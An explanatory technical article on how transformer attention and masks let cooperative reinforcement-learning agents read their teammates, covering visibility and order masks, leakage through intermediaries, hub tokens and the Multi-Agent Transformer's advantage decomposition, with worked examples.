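# Transformer attention over teammates in cooperative agents: masks, interpretability and reliability

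## How an agent reads its teammates through attention

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. The agents may be cars at a simulated junction, players in a simulated football match or soldiers of one army in a computer game. Around 2018, researchers began to connect agents with attention, the central operation of the transformer, a neural network design that was first developed for machine translation. Attention gives every teammate a weight between 0 and 1, and the agent uses the weighted sum of what its teammates observe, do or send. A mask excludes beforehand any teammates that the agent may not read. The method is appealing because the weights are supposed to identify the teammates that matter. Whether they do has to be tested by experiment, and it depends on some details of how the weights and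 their sum are calculated.

### Partial views and a shared reward

An agent needs its teammates' information because it sees only part of the world. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) explains the usual formal model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. No agent directly observes the state of the world. All agents act at the same time, each choosing an action based on its own history of observations and actions. The joint action moves the world to a new state, the team receives a single reward, and every agent receives a new observation. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its history into an action. The goal of training is to find the set of policies, one per agent, that collects the most reward over time.

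Most of what the other agents know is irrelevant to an agent's current decision. In *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Iqbal and Sha (2019) give the example of a football defender, who has to watch the nearby attackers and the player with the ball but rarely the opposing goalkeeper. The attackers who matter change during play. In *TarMAC*, Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018) imagine a team of rescue robots in which news of smoke in the kitchen matters to the firefighter but very little to the bomb-defuser.

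Many of these systems learn with an actor, the network that chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. After each step the training algorithm computes $r + \gamma V(h') - V(h)$, where $r$ is the reward received, $V$ is the critic's estimate, $h$ and $h'$ are the agent's records before and after the step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The algorithm makes the chosen action more likely if the result is positive, meaning that the step went better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it is negative. Training uses the critic only for this calculation, so engineers can usually drop it afterward.

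Training mostly happens in simulation, where the algorithm has access to everything, so the critic can take in all agents' observations and actions while each actor receives only the information its agent will have in use. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution, and according to Amato it is the most common arrangement. It also eases a problem specific to teams. An agent's teammates learn while it does, so from its point of view the rules of the environment keep changing. A critic that receives every agent's actions can account for much of that change.

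*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a standard test of such methods. It has 14 battles in the game StarCraft II and scores methods by the share they win. A separate agent controls each soldier and sees only what lies within a fixed radius, while the critic may use the full state of the map in training.

SMAC was still widely used in 2025, according to *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but a high win rate on its maps is poor evidence that agents read their teammates well, or that they need to read them at all. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained policies that received only the agent's identity and the time step, and found just four maps on which these policies could not learn to play well. The armies in SMAC start each battle with the same soldiers in the same places,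 so a memorised sequence of moves often wins. SMACv2, the replacement, randomises both the soldiers and their starting positions.

### Concatenation and averaging

The simplest way to give a network every agent's information is to concatenate all the observations and actions into one long input. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) introduced MADDPG, an algorithm whose critics use this kind of input. The paper lists as a drawback that the input grows with the number of agents.

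In *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026) calculate how the critics' inputs grow with the number of agents. With $n$ agents, $o$ numbers per observation and $a$ numbers per action, each of the $n$ critics has $n(o+a)$ inputs, so the computation in their first layers grows with $n^2$. If $o+a$ is 60, three agents need 180 inputs per critic and 540 in all, while 27 agents, the size of the largest SMAC team, need 1,620 per critic and 43,740 in all. To reduce this, they give each critic input from only the few nearest agents. On a navigation task with three to nine agents, critics that took in two neighbours did as well as the full version or better, with the largest gain at five agents, though they expect the missing information to hurt in larger teams. The method also relies on a hand-written rule that the nearest agents are the relevant ones,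 which would fail the football defender whenever the ball is on the far side of the pitch.

A concatenated input also has a fixed length and order. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, point out that such a controller cannot handle a change in the number of agents, or even in their order. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *UPDeT*, object that fixed dimensions prevent an agent that has learned one battle, such as three against three, from moving directly to another, such as five against six.

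The alternative that Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed, CommNet, averages. If $z_j$ is the vector that stands for teammate $j$, agent $i$ receives

$$c_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} z_j .$$

The average has the same length for any team size and does not depend on the order of the teammates. At a simulated traffic junction, the simplest version of CommNet had a collision in 2.2 per cent of runs, while a comparable controller with concatenated inputs had one in 12.5 per cent.

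However, an average does not show who sent which message. Suppose one teammate sends +1 for an enemy on its left and another sends −1 for an enemy on its right. The average is 0, the same as if both had kept silent, and it stays 0 if the two swap messages. A longer vector eases the problem, since different agents can write to different parts of it, but every message still has weight $1/(n-1)$, so a vital one counts for less as the team grows. In the junction task, many of the vectors that CommNet's cars sent were close to zero. Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave the broadcast channel as a possible reason: "if everyone talks at the same time, no-one can understand". *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora, 2025) makes the same criticism of aggregation in general, which can erase the differences between neighbouring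 agents.

### The attention computation

Attention keeps the sum but replaces the equal weights with weights that depend on the situation. The usual version is scaled dot-product attention, from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017).

It starts from agent tokens. A small network turns each agent's observation, action or message into a vector $z$ of fixed length, and this vector is the agent's token. Three matrices of learned numbers, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, then produce three further vectors. The reader $i$ gets a query $q_i = W_Q z_i$, which encodes what it is looking for. Each teammate $j$ gets a key $k_j = W_K z_j$, which encodes what it has to offer, and a value $v_j = W_V z_j$, which is the content it passes on. The rest is

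$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + m_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad x_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well teammate $j$'s key fits the reader's query. Its main part is the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Each query and key has $d_k$ entries. The mask is a table with an entry $m_{ij}$ for each pair of reader and teammate, which is 0 where reading is allowed and minus infinity where it is forbidden. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that are never negative and add up to 1; the index $l$ runs over the same teammates as $j$. The output $x_i$ is the weighted sum of the values and the only information the reader receives from the others.

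Learning depends on the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. For $d_k = 64$, the size that Vaswani and colleagues used, the standard deviation is 8, so two teammates' scores would often differ by 8 or more. Since $e^8$ is about 3,000, the teammate with the higher score would get almost all the weight, and the gradient, from which the network learns, would almost vanish. Dividing the scores by 8 brings their standard deviation back to 1.

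If an agent's three teammates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Masking the first teammate sets its score to minus infinity and its exponential to 0, so the other two weights rise to about 0.73 and 0.27. The first teammate's weight is divided between the other two in proportion to their original weights. The mask belongs before the softmax because deleting the first weight afterwards would leave weights that add up to 0.33.

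What the agent receives from a teammate depends on the size of that teammate's value as well as its attention weight. If the first teammate's value has size 1 and the third's has size 10, the third contributes 0.9 to the unmasked sum despite its weight of 0.09, while the first contributes 0.67.

Most systems run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and join their outputs. Each head has its own three matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads, arguing that a single head has to average over everything it needs. For the football defender, one head could in principle attend to the nearest attacker and another to the player with the ball. A full transformer also stacks these attention layers, with a small network after each. From the second layer on, every token already combines information from several agents.

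Since all agents share the three matrices, the same network can process three tokens or 27, in any order. The number of scores still grows with $n^2$, but each is a single dot product, which takes little compute compared with a wider critic. An agent can tell who sent what only as far as the tokens and their weights carry that information, and if all scores are equal, attention reduces to averaging. The matrices are trained on the task along with the rest of the network. Das and colleagues stress that their system learns its attention weights from the team's reward alone, without examples of correct attention. Training favors whatever weights help, without checking them against a human idea of relevance.

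### Soft and hard attention

The computation above is soft attention. An exponential is never 0, so every teammate that the mask permits gets some positive weight, even if its information is useless. In a large team, these small weights add up. If the one relevant teammate scores 2 and twenty others score 0, the relevant one gets a weight of 0.27 and the others share 0.73. It would need a score of about 5.2 to get a weight of 0.9.

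Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network*, raised this objection and a more fundamental one, that softmax weights are only relative. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 produce the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. An agent that has no use for any of its teammates must still give them weights that sum to 1. One solution is to let the agent attend to its own token as well. Das and colleagues found that this improved performance, especially for an agent that had already reached its goal and only had to stay there.

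With hard attention, an agent reads some teammates and ignores the others entirely. A yes-or-no choice gives no gradient, because a small change in the network's parameters either leaves the choice as it was or flips it. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth substitute for random sampling that lets gradients through. Their network, G2ANet, first outputs a 0 or 1 for each pair of agents and then computes soft weights. In their equations, the 0 or 1 multiplies the score before the softmax and the weight after it. A rejected teammate therefore adds nothing to the sum, but its score of 0 still counts in the softmax denominator. Rejecting the first of the three teammates would leave weights of 0.58 and 0.21, whereas masking it would leave 0.73 and 0.27.

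A mask and a hard choice both keep a teammate out of the sum. The designer or the environment usually fixes the mask, for instance through the range of a radio, while the network learns the hard choice. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents TarMAC as an example of attention over messages with continuous weights, and G2ANet as one that first decides whether to communicate.

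### Where attention can sit

The same attention formula can be used in a critic, in the receiver of messages, in an agent's own policy or in one joint policy for the whole team. Selective attention means something different in each.

Attention in a critic is used only during training. In Iqbal and Sha's Multi-Actor-Attention-Critic, each token is built from one agent's observation and action, and the critic estimates an agent's future reward from its own token and a weighted sum of the others. Weighting the relevant agents more heavily gives a cleaner estimate of how good an action was, given what those agents were doing. The actors never receive the weighted sum, and the critic is discarded after training, so the trained agents act without attending to one another. The attention weights can suggest which agents' observations and actions helped to predict reward, but they don't show which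 teammates an agent relies on when it acts.

When an agent applies attention to incoming messages, the weights affect its next action, and a badly placed weight can make that action worse. In TarMAC, the sender attaches a signature to each message, which serves as the key, and the receiver forms the query from its own memory, so both agents influence the weight. This attention does not save bandwidth, because every agent broadcasts to all the others and the receiver weights messages only after they arrive.

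When attention runs inside an agent's own policy, teammates send the agent nothing. UPDeT, Hu and colleagues' system, splits what one agent sees into entities, makes a token for each, and adds another for the agent's memory. A teammate's token holds what the agent can see of that teammate, such as its position and health in SMAC, but nothing of what the teammate itself can see. The output for an enemy's token gives the value of attacking that enemy. This attention sorts what is in the agent's own field of view, so it cannot make up for information outside it.

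A joint policy pools all observations and computes everyone's actions in one network. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) presents one such policy, the Multi-Agent Transformer, which generates the actions one agent at a time. Amato points out that it needs centralised execution, because each action depends on what the other agents observe, although papers often classify it as decentralised. In a joint policy, attention selects which parts of the shared pool influence each agent's action, so the design requires the pool to be available at every step.

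Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora use attention in both the actor and the critic of such a team for simulated football, where all players choose their actions at once. They kept each player's own token out of the actor's later layers so that the actor has to rely on the output of attention. This doesn't force a player to use information from its teammates, because in their equations it can also attend to its own token. A player whose heads put nearly all their weight on that token largely ignores its teammates.

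## Masks that limit which teammates an agent can read

A visibility mask lets an agent read only the teammates that it can observe or receive messages from. Within a single attention layer, this restriction follows from the attention formula and needs no experimental confirmation. With two or more layers, an agent can still get information from a masked teammate indirectly, by reading another teammate that can read the masked one.

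### The guarantee within one layer

If agent $i$ may not read agent $j$, the mask fixes $j$'s attention weight at exactly 0 in every situation, whatever the learned values in the matrices. A network can also learn to give an irrelevant teammate a weight close to 0, but that weight may rise in situations that didn't occur in training.

The forbidden link carries no gradient either. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the reader's output $x_i$, the gradients that flow back through the link are

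$$\alpha_{ij}\, g_i \ \text{ for the value } v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij}\; g_i\cdot(v_j - x_i) \ \text{ for the score } s_{ij}.$$

When a mask stops agent $i$ from reading teammate $j$, the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is 0. The gradients that would reach $j$'s key and value through this link both contain $\alpha_{ij}$ as a factor, so they are also 0. Training therefore never adjusts $j$'s key or value to help $i$ through this link, although $j$'s token still influences the shared matrices through other agents that attend to it.

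When a mask blocks some teammates, the attention weights on the rest grow in proportion. If the blocked teammates would have received 0.9 of the weight, every remaining weight grows tenfold. A high weight under a mask is therefore weak evidence that a teammate is relevant, since that teammate may only be more relevant than the others the agent is allowed to read.

If the mask forbids an agent to read anyone, every exponential in its row is 0, so the softmax divides 0 by 0 and the result is undefined. Some programmers avoid this error by using a large negative number, such as $-10^9$, instead of minus infinity. This makes no difference in a row with at least one permitted entry, because the exponentials of the masked scores still round to 0. But if every entry is masked, all the scores are equal, so every forbidden teammate gets the same positive weight and the mask fails without an error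 message.

If the mask permits only one teammate, the row is well defined, but that teammate gets a weight of 1 whatever its score. The gradient for the score is 0 here too, because $x_i$ equals $v_j$, so the agent cannot learn through its attention weights to read this teammate less. Designers can solve both problems by letting each agent read its own token, as Das and colleagues did in TarMAC, or by adding an empty token that stands for no one. If the teammate scores 0 and an empty token with a value of zero scores 3, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, and the agent receives only about 5% of the teammate's value.

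### Information that passes through intermediaries

In this example, three agents form a chain, A–B–C. Each agent may read itself and its immediate neighbors, so A may not read C. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each agent gives equal weight to every agent it may read and that each layer only averages.

In the first layer, A's token becomes half A and half B, while B's becomes one third each of A, B and C. In the second layer, A averages these two tokens. Half of the result comes from B's token, and a third of that token came from C, so C's share is one sixth.

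| A's token | from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| After two layers | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |

The mask sets A's attention weight on C to 0 in both layers, but A still receives C's information through B. Learned weights can make C's share of A's information much larger. If B puts nearly all its weight on C in the first layer and A puts nearly all its weight on B in the second, nearly all of A's information comes from C.

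After $L$ layers, an agent can hold information from teammates up to $L$ links away in the communication graph. The first layer reaches direct neighbours, and each further layer extends the reach by one link because the tokens it reads already contain information from their own neighbours. The mask may seem to limit an agent to information from its direct neighbours, but it only guarantees that nothing from beyond $L$ links can arrive in a single pass.

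The count of links starts from what each token contains before the first layer. If B's token encodes B's whole observation, and B can see C, then A learns something about C by reading B in the first layer. Memory also extends the reach over time, because when an agent stores the result of one step and teammates read it in the next, the information can travel up to another $L$ links.

Whether this matters depends on what the mask represents. If it represents sight, and the agents exchange no messages, A cannot obtain B's updated token when deployed. A simulator that computes all rows together still gives A that token, so a good score in simulation can depend on information the deployed agent will lack. If the mask represents radio links, B can send its updated token, and the second layer is legitimate as long as there is time for a second message.

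*Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2020) permits only one attention layer in decentralised use, because a second layer could give an agent information that a teammate can see but it cannot. In Hu and colleagues' UPDeT, each agent runs its own transformer over only what it can see itself. This transformer can have any number of layers, because its tokens never contain information from outside the agent's view, but every agent has to repeat the computation.

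### Layers as rounds of radio messages

*Controlling Collectives of AI Agents in Reasoning Space with Spatial Transformers* (Vatnsdal, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, a system designed to spread information through intermediaries. COMPASS steers simulated flocks of robots with plain-language commands such as "go east". Each robot runs a small language model on the command, then combines the model's internal state with the robot's own velocity, its mean distance to its neighbours, and the difference between its velocity and theirs. The result is the robot's agent token, which enters a transformer with four attention layers.

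The mask lets each robot read only from robots within 4 metres, itself included, so every row of the attention table has at least one permitted entry. Each layer corresponds to one round of messages between neighbours, and a robot computes only its own row from the tokens it has received. After four layers, it has information from robots up to four links away, which is at most 16 metres. Some velocity information from robots five links away can also reach it, because each starting token already reflects the neighbours' velocities.

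COMPASS learned to imitate a central controller in teams of 32 and 64 robots, and Vatnsdal and colleagues then tested it on teams of 8 to 1,024. The robots start at a density of one per 4 square metres, so 64 of them fill a disc about 18 metres across, which four links can nearly span. A team of 1,024 starts on a disc about 72 metres across, where each robot can draw on at most about 200 others. In the largest tests, most of the team was therefore out of each robot's reach, which had hardly happened in training.

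With the command "go east", the error in the flock's heading fell from 2.79 degrees for 8 robots to 0.34 degrees for 1,024. Vatnsdal and colleagues credit the consensus among many robots that reason differently. However, simple averaging could account for much of the improvement, because they measured the heading of the flock's centre of mass, in which the independent errors of individual robots cancel. With 128 times as many robots, averaging alone would cut the error about elevenfold, and the measured reduction is about eightfold. The result shows that restricted reading scales to large flocks, but it is not evidence that the attention weights pick out the most informative neighbours.

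In another version, the robots had no spatial transformer, and each language model received its neighbours' positions and velocities as text. A flock of 64 broke into 15 groups and flew at half the commanded speed, which was worse than with no communication. Limiting each model to nearby teammates did not keep it focused on the task, as its written reasoning was mostly about their positions and hardly about the direction to fly in.

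COMPASS guards against this with a second mask, inside each robot's language model. The information a robot gathers from its teammates returns to the language model as a single vector, placed after the command and the written reasoning. The model's causal mask lets each token attend only to earlier ones, so the vector can attend to the command without the command attending to the vector.

### Exchange through group and hub tokens

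A mask based on distance leaves the number of links to the density of the team. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Collaboration via Graph Modeling in Reinforcement Learning*, control the number directly. In their system, f-MAT, agents never read one another. The designer sorts them into overlapping groups, and each group has a token of its own, which starts as the average of its members' tokens. The mask for the first half of a layer is

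$$M(i,f) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if agent } i \text{ belongs to group } f \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and each group token reads its members. The second half uses the same table in the opposite direction, so that each agent reads the groups to which it belongs.

In their example, agents 1, 2 and 3 form one group and agents 2 and 4 another. After one layer, agent 1 has information from agents 2 and 3 through the first group's token. Agent 2 belongs to both groups, so it has information from every agent. In the second layer, the first group's token reads agent 2 again and passes agent 4's information to agent 1. That information has crossed four links, from agent 4 to the second group, to agent 2, to the first group and to agent 1. In general, information can cross $2L$ such links in $L$ layers.

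The computation grows with the number of group memberships instead of the number of pairs of agents. With $m$ groups of at most $S$ agents each, $L$ layers take on the order of $m \cdot S \cdot L$ computation. One test task has 144 gates on a 12 by 12 grid, which must line up to let traffic pass. One group for each row and each column makes 24 groups of 12, or 288 memberships, compared with 20,736 pairs in ordinary attention. Two layers still connect every gate to every other, since every row crosses every column.

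On this grid, f-MAT with one layer took 0.0096 seconds to choose all actions, and the Multi-Agent Transformer took 0.27 seconds. The mask explains only part of the difference. The Multi-Agent Transformer uses an order mask, under which each agent reads the actions of those that decided before it, so it must generate the 144 actions one at a time, while f-MAT generates them all at once. A variant that drops attention from this stage but still generates the actions one by one took 0.16 seconds.

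Limiting which teammates each agent could read did not lower f-MAT's reward much, and in one task it may have helped. On the grid, f-MAT came close to the Multi-Agent Transformer, in which every agent reads every other. In a simulated power network with 6 generators, the Multi-Agent Transformer did best of the methods compared, but with 20 generators it did worst, while f-MAT was among the best. Fan and colleagues suspect that observations from distant generators were a distraction. However, the two systems also generate actions differently, so the masks may not explain the difference in results. In a third task, with 28 traffic lights in Monaco, Fan and colleagues assigned the lights to groups at random and added each light's direct neighbours. f-MAT again matched the Multi-Agent Transformer, but each group had about 15 or 20 lights, more than half of the network, so this result is only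 weak evidence about whether the choice of teammates matters.

On the 12 by 12 grid, three layers generally worked well, and adding a fourth or fifth improved the results little. Fan and colleagues attribute this to over-smoothing, in which the agents' information becomes too similar. In the chain A–B–C, if the averaging continues for many layers, all three tokens approach the same mixture, 2/7 from A, 3/7 from B and 2/7 from C, which leaves nothing to distinguish one agent from another. Real transformers slow this down by adding each layer's input to its output.

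A hub extends the idea of a group token to a single group for the whole team. *Gamma-World* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a hub to generate video of a shared world, mainly the game Minecraft, from every player's point of view at once. The players' actions are inputs, so attention keeps the views consistent but does not choose actions. Each player's picture is divided into small patches, with one token per patch. A patch token can read the patches of its own player and a set of hub tokens, and the hub tokens can read all tokens. The mask also blocks reading from later stretches of video.

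With $P$ players, $S$ patches per frame and $K$ hub tokens, dense attention within a frame needs $P^2S^2$ scores, while the hub version needs

$$PS\,(S+K) + K\,(PS+K),$$

which grows only linearly with the number of players. With 100 patches, 8 hub tokens and 8 players, that makes about 93,000 scores instead of 640,000. For 2 players the figures are about 23,000 and 40,000, a much smaller saving.

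Under this mask, any player's information can still reach any other player in two layers, and the network has 28. The hub limits how much information can pass between players, because everything that one player's picture contributes to another's has to go through eight vectors per frame of compressed video. This limit did little harm. On a standard measure of video quality, where lower is better, the hub version scored 223.4 and the version with dense attention scored 228.5. Each version did slightly better on two of four other measures. Liu and colleagues trained the system on two players and then ran it with four, but they show the four-player results as examples without scores, so it is unclear how well eight vectors work for a larger team.

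When the system generates video continuously, it reuses stored keys and values from earlier frames. It keeps a separate store for each player and another for the hub, because a single shared store would let each player's patches read the other players' past directly, bypassing the mask.

### Robot arms that read everything

Some models let each agent read all of its teammates. *MAWAM* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that controls teams of two to four robot arms. One transformer jointly generates every robot's next movements and a prediction of what each robot's cameras will show. It has no visibility mask, so all tokens for views, joint positions and movements can read one another, across robots and across the predicted time span.

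A comparison version, in which no robot could read another's tokens, had the same network size, demonstrations and amount of training. Losing access to teammates' tokens reduced success most where one arm's movement had to wait for another's. In a simulated relay, in which four arms pass a shoe down a line, success fell from 95 to 39 per cent. It fell from 78 to 54 per cent when one arm had to hold up a lid while another put food inside, but only from 100 to 99 per cent when the arms lifted a barrier together. In three tasks with two real robots, mean success fell from 67.8 to 52.2 per cent over 90 trials.

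In another test of the relay, the experimenters held one arm still for 16 control steps after it had released the shoe. The arm due to receive the shoe started a median of 12 steps later than usual with the full model and 6 steps later without cross-reading. The full model completed 99 per cent of these relays, and the version without cross-reading completed 44 per cent. The arms without cross-reading still delayed somewhat because they had their cameras. A mask stops agents from reading one another inside the network, but they can still learn about one another by watching what happens in their shared environment.

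These experiments compare reading every teammate with reading none. In the relay, an arm might need to read only the arms on either side of it, and a mask that limits it to those neighbors might do just as well as reading the whole team. Unrestricted reading also requires every camera's pictures to reach a single computation and the robots to move in lockstep, which a flock of 1,024 robots could not do. The computation took 1.40 seconds for two arms and 1.85 seconds for four, and the model handles only fixed teams of up to four.

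### Language models that share a cache

The question of which teammates can read each other also arises when they are copies of one language model working on the same problem. Each token is then a piece of text rather than an agent. The model writes one token at a time, using attention to read the earlier tokens, whose keys and values the program stores in a cache. If several copies share the cache, each can read what the others are writing before they finish.

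Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025), in *Hogwild! Inference*, built such a system for models that reason at length before they answer. Each worker reads the cache in a fixed order, starting with the task and all workers' finished paragraphs, then the others' unfinished paragraphs, and last its own. When a worker completes a paragraph, the program moves it to the end of the shared history, much like a message in a group chat. This keeps the workers' latest steps close together. If each worker's text formed one long block, thousands of tokens would soon separate those steps, and the workers would attend less to each other even though no mask prevented it.

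The workers process their newest tokens at the same time, layer by layer, and each can read the other's newest token before that token has passed through all the layers. An ordinary causal mask would let at most one of them read the other's token this way.

The same team compared workers that could read none of each other's text, only finished paragraphs, or every token as soon as it was written. The workers solved mathematical problems in pairs, and another language model, GPT-4o, rated their collaboration from 1 to 6. Pairs with immediate access scored clearly higher than pairs that saw only finished paragraphs, and independent workers scored lowest. The ratings measure how collaborative the text looks, not whether the answers are right. In separate tests, the system reached correct answers in fewer consecutive steps than a single copy of the model, and the gains were larger with more workers.

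The workers could read one another's text but did not always use it. Rodionov and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning often continued their own text without taking into account that another worker had found a mistake or already solved the problem. Every thousand tokens, the program therefore starts a random worker's next paragraph with a question about whether its work is redundant. This often, but not always, led the workers to detect duplicated work. The smallest model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, lost track of the task altogether, and one with 4 billion did so to a lesser extent.

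*Group Think* (Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues, 2025) lets each worker read the prompt and everything that any worker has written so far. The paper describes two ways to do this. One changes the causal mask so that each worker can read the other workers' text. The other leaves the mask alone and interleaves the workers' tokens in the cache in the order in which they were written. Each worker has its own block of position numbers, say 111 to 160 for the first and 171 to 220 for the second. The mask depends on the order of writing rather than the position numbers, so a token at position 130 can read one at position 175 if that one was written earlier.

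The comparison with independent workers isolates the effect of access fairly well, because it uses the same models and the same number of parallel workers. One task was to list 100 items of one kind, such as male names. Workers who could read each other's lists divided the work without instructions on how to do so, for example by taking names from different cultures. At first, n of these workers covered the list about n times as fast as a single worker. They had no clear advantage over independent workers when each worker wrote only a little, since coordination takes some text. Their advantage grew with more workers and longer outputs, as independent workers increasingly repeated items that others had already listed.

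## Masks that set the order in which agents decide

When teammates choose their actions at the same moment, none of them knows what the others will do, so two players may both run for the ball or both leave it. An order mask addresses this by letting each agent read the actions chosen by the agents before it. The order exists only inside the computation, and all the actions take effect together once every agent has one. The standard design of this kind is the Multi-Agent Transformer of Wen and colleagues.

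### An open encoder and a triangular decoder

The network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder makes a token from each agent's observation and applies attention without a mask, so every token can use information from every agent's observation. The encoder is also the critic, with an output layer that estimates future reward from each token. The decoder is the actor, and it applies the order mask. For three agents, the mask permits the following attention:

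| Deciding now | Start symbol | Agent 1's action | Agent 2's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Agent 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The permitted entries form a triangle, and the start symbol gives the first agent something to read. A second masked attention step relates the actions to the encoder's tokens, and a small network turns the result into a probability for each possible action. The policy of the agent in place $m$ is therefore

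$$\pi(a_m \mid \hat o_1, \dots, \hat o_n,\; a_1, \dots, a_{m-1}),$$

where $\hat o_1$ to $\hat o_n$ are the encoder's tokens and $a_1$ to $a_{m-1}$ are the earlier agents' actions. The order mask restricts only the reading of actions. The first agent to decide can already use what the last one observes, but it doesn't know what the last one will do.

Information can get past a visibility mask through intermediaries. A triangular mask blocks later actions however many layers the network has, because every token that an agent may read comes from an earlier place in the order and contains only actions from still earlier places.

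Training shuffles the agents at every iteration, so an agent's place in the order gives little information about it. Wen and colleagues therefore label each observation with the agent's identity and leave out the position markers that transformers normally use. They compared identity labels with position markers on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose six joints are separate agents. Identity labels did much better, and using both brought no further gain.

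### Acting in turn, training in parallel

When the agents act, the encoder runs once per time step and the decoder runs once per agent. The program samples the first agent's action, feeds it back into the decoder, samples the second agent's action, and so on. Each agent's probabilities depend on the actions already chosen, so a team of 27 needs 27 decoder passes per time step.

During training, the program already has the actions it stored during play. It feeds the whole sequence into the decoder at once, shifted by one place so that each agent's position holds the previous agent's action, and obtains all the probabilities in a single pass. This only works with the mask. Without it, the second agent could read its own stored action in the third position, and the network would learn to copy that action instead of working it out, which would fail in real play because the action wouldn't exist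 yet.

Amato contrasts the Multi-Agent Transformer with HAPPO, an earlier method from an overlapping group of researchers. HAPPO updates the agents' policies in sequence and lets the agents act in parallel, while the Multi-Agent Transformer updates the policies in parallel and has the agents act in sequence.

### The advantage decomposition theorem

The argument for deciding in sequence rests on an identity about advantages. An advantage is the amount by which a choice beats the current policy's average result. Let $Q(o, a_1, \dots, a_m)$ be the expected future reward if the team observes $o$, the first $m$ agents take these actions and the remaining agents follow their current policy. With no actions fixed, this is $V(o)$, the value of the situation itself. The advantage of agent $m$, given what its predecessors chose, is

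$$A_m = Q(o, a_1, \dots, a_m) - Q(o, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1}).$$

The multi-agent advantage decomposition theorem states that these individual advantages add up to the advantage of the whole joint action:

$$Q(o, a_1, \dots, a_n) - V(o) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_m .$$

To prove it, write out the sum:

$$[Q(o,a_1) - V(o)] + [Q(o,a_1,a_2) - Q(o,a_1)] + \dots + [Q(o,a_1,\dots,a_n) - Q(o,a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})].$$

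Every term except $V(o)$ and the last $Q$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum reduces to the left-hand side of the theorem. The proof uses only the definitions and works for any order of the agents.

Suppose two robots carrying a table have to leave by the same door. The left door earns 1, the right door earns 2, and choosing different doors earns 0. Both robots currently choose at random, so the value of the situation is the average of 1, 0, 0 and 2, which is 0.75. If the first robot goes left, the team can expect 0.5, and if it goes right, the team can expect 1.

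| First robot, second robot | Reward | First robot's advantage | Second robot's advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 1 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| left, right | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| right, left | 0 | +0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| right, right | 2 | +0.25 | +1 | +1.25 |

In each row the sum equals the reward minus 0.75. The second robot's best choice depends on the first robot's, since the right door has an advantage of +1 if the first robot went right and −0.5 if it went left. If the second robot can read the first robot's action, it can always match it, even while the first is still choosing at random. Robots that choose independently can match reliably only after both have settled on the same door.

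An agent's advantages average to zero under its own policy, so unless all its actions are equally good, at least one has a positive advantage. If every agent in turn picks such an action, the theorem ensures that the joint action is better than the team's average. Each agent searches only its own actions, so the number of options to examine is the sum of the action counts, whereas a search over joint actions has to examine their product. For ten agents with ten actions each, that makes 100 options instead of 10 billion. (For the two robots it is four either way.)

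Other methods achieve a similar saving by assuming that the team's value splits into parts that each involve only a few agents. Amato notes that this limits the values they can represent. Deciding in sequence doesn't need this assumption because, by the chain rule of probability, any joint policy is a product of each agent's action probabilities given the earlier agents' actions. But each agent has to know what the earlier agents chose.

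The search that needs less computation finds a joint action that is better than average but may be far from the best. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (Zhao, Gao and Li, 2026) describes a game that shows this. Two agents earn 1 if both choose A and 100 if both choose B. They earn 0 if only the second chooses B, and lose 100 if only the first does. When both choose at random, they earn an average of 0.5 if the first agent picks A and 0 if it picks B, so the first agent's advantage is positive for A and negative for B. If it picks A, the second agent does best to pick A too, and the team earns 1 instead of 100. Once the second agent has learned to answer B with B, B becomes the better first choice, but the second agent learns this only if the first keeps trying B.

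### The comparison with MAT-Dec

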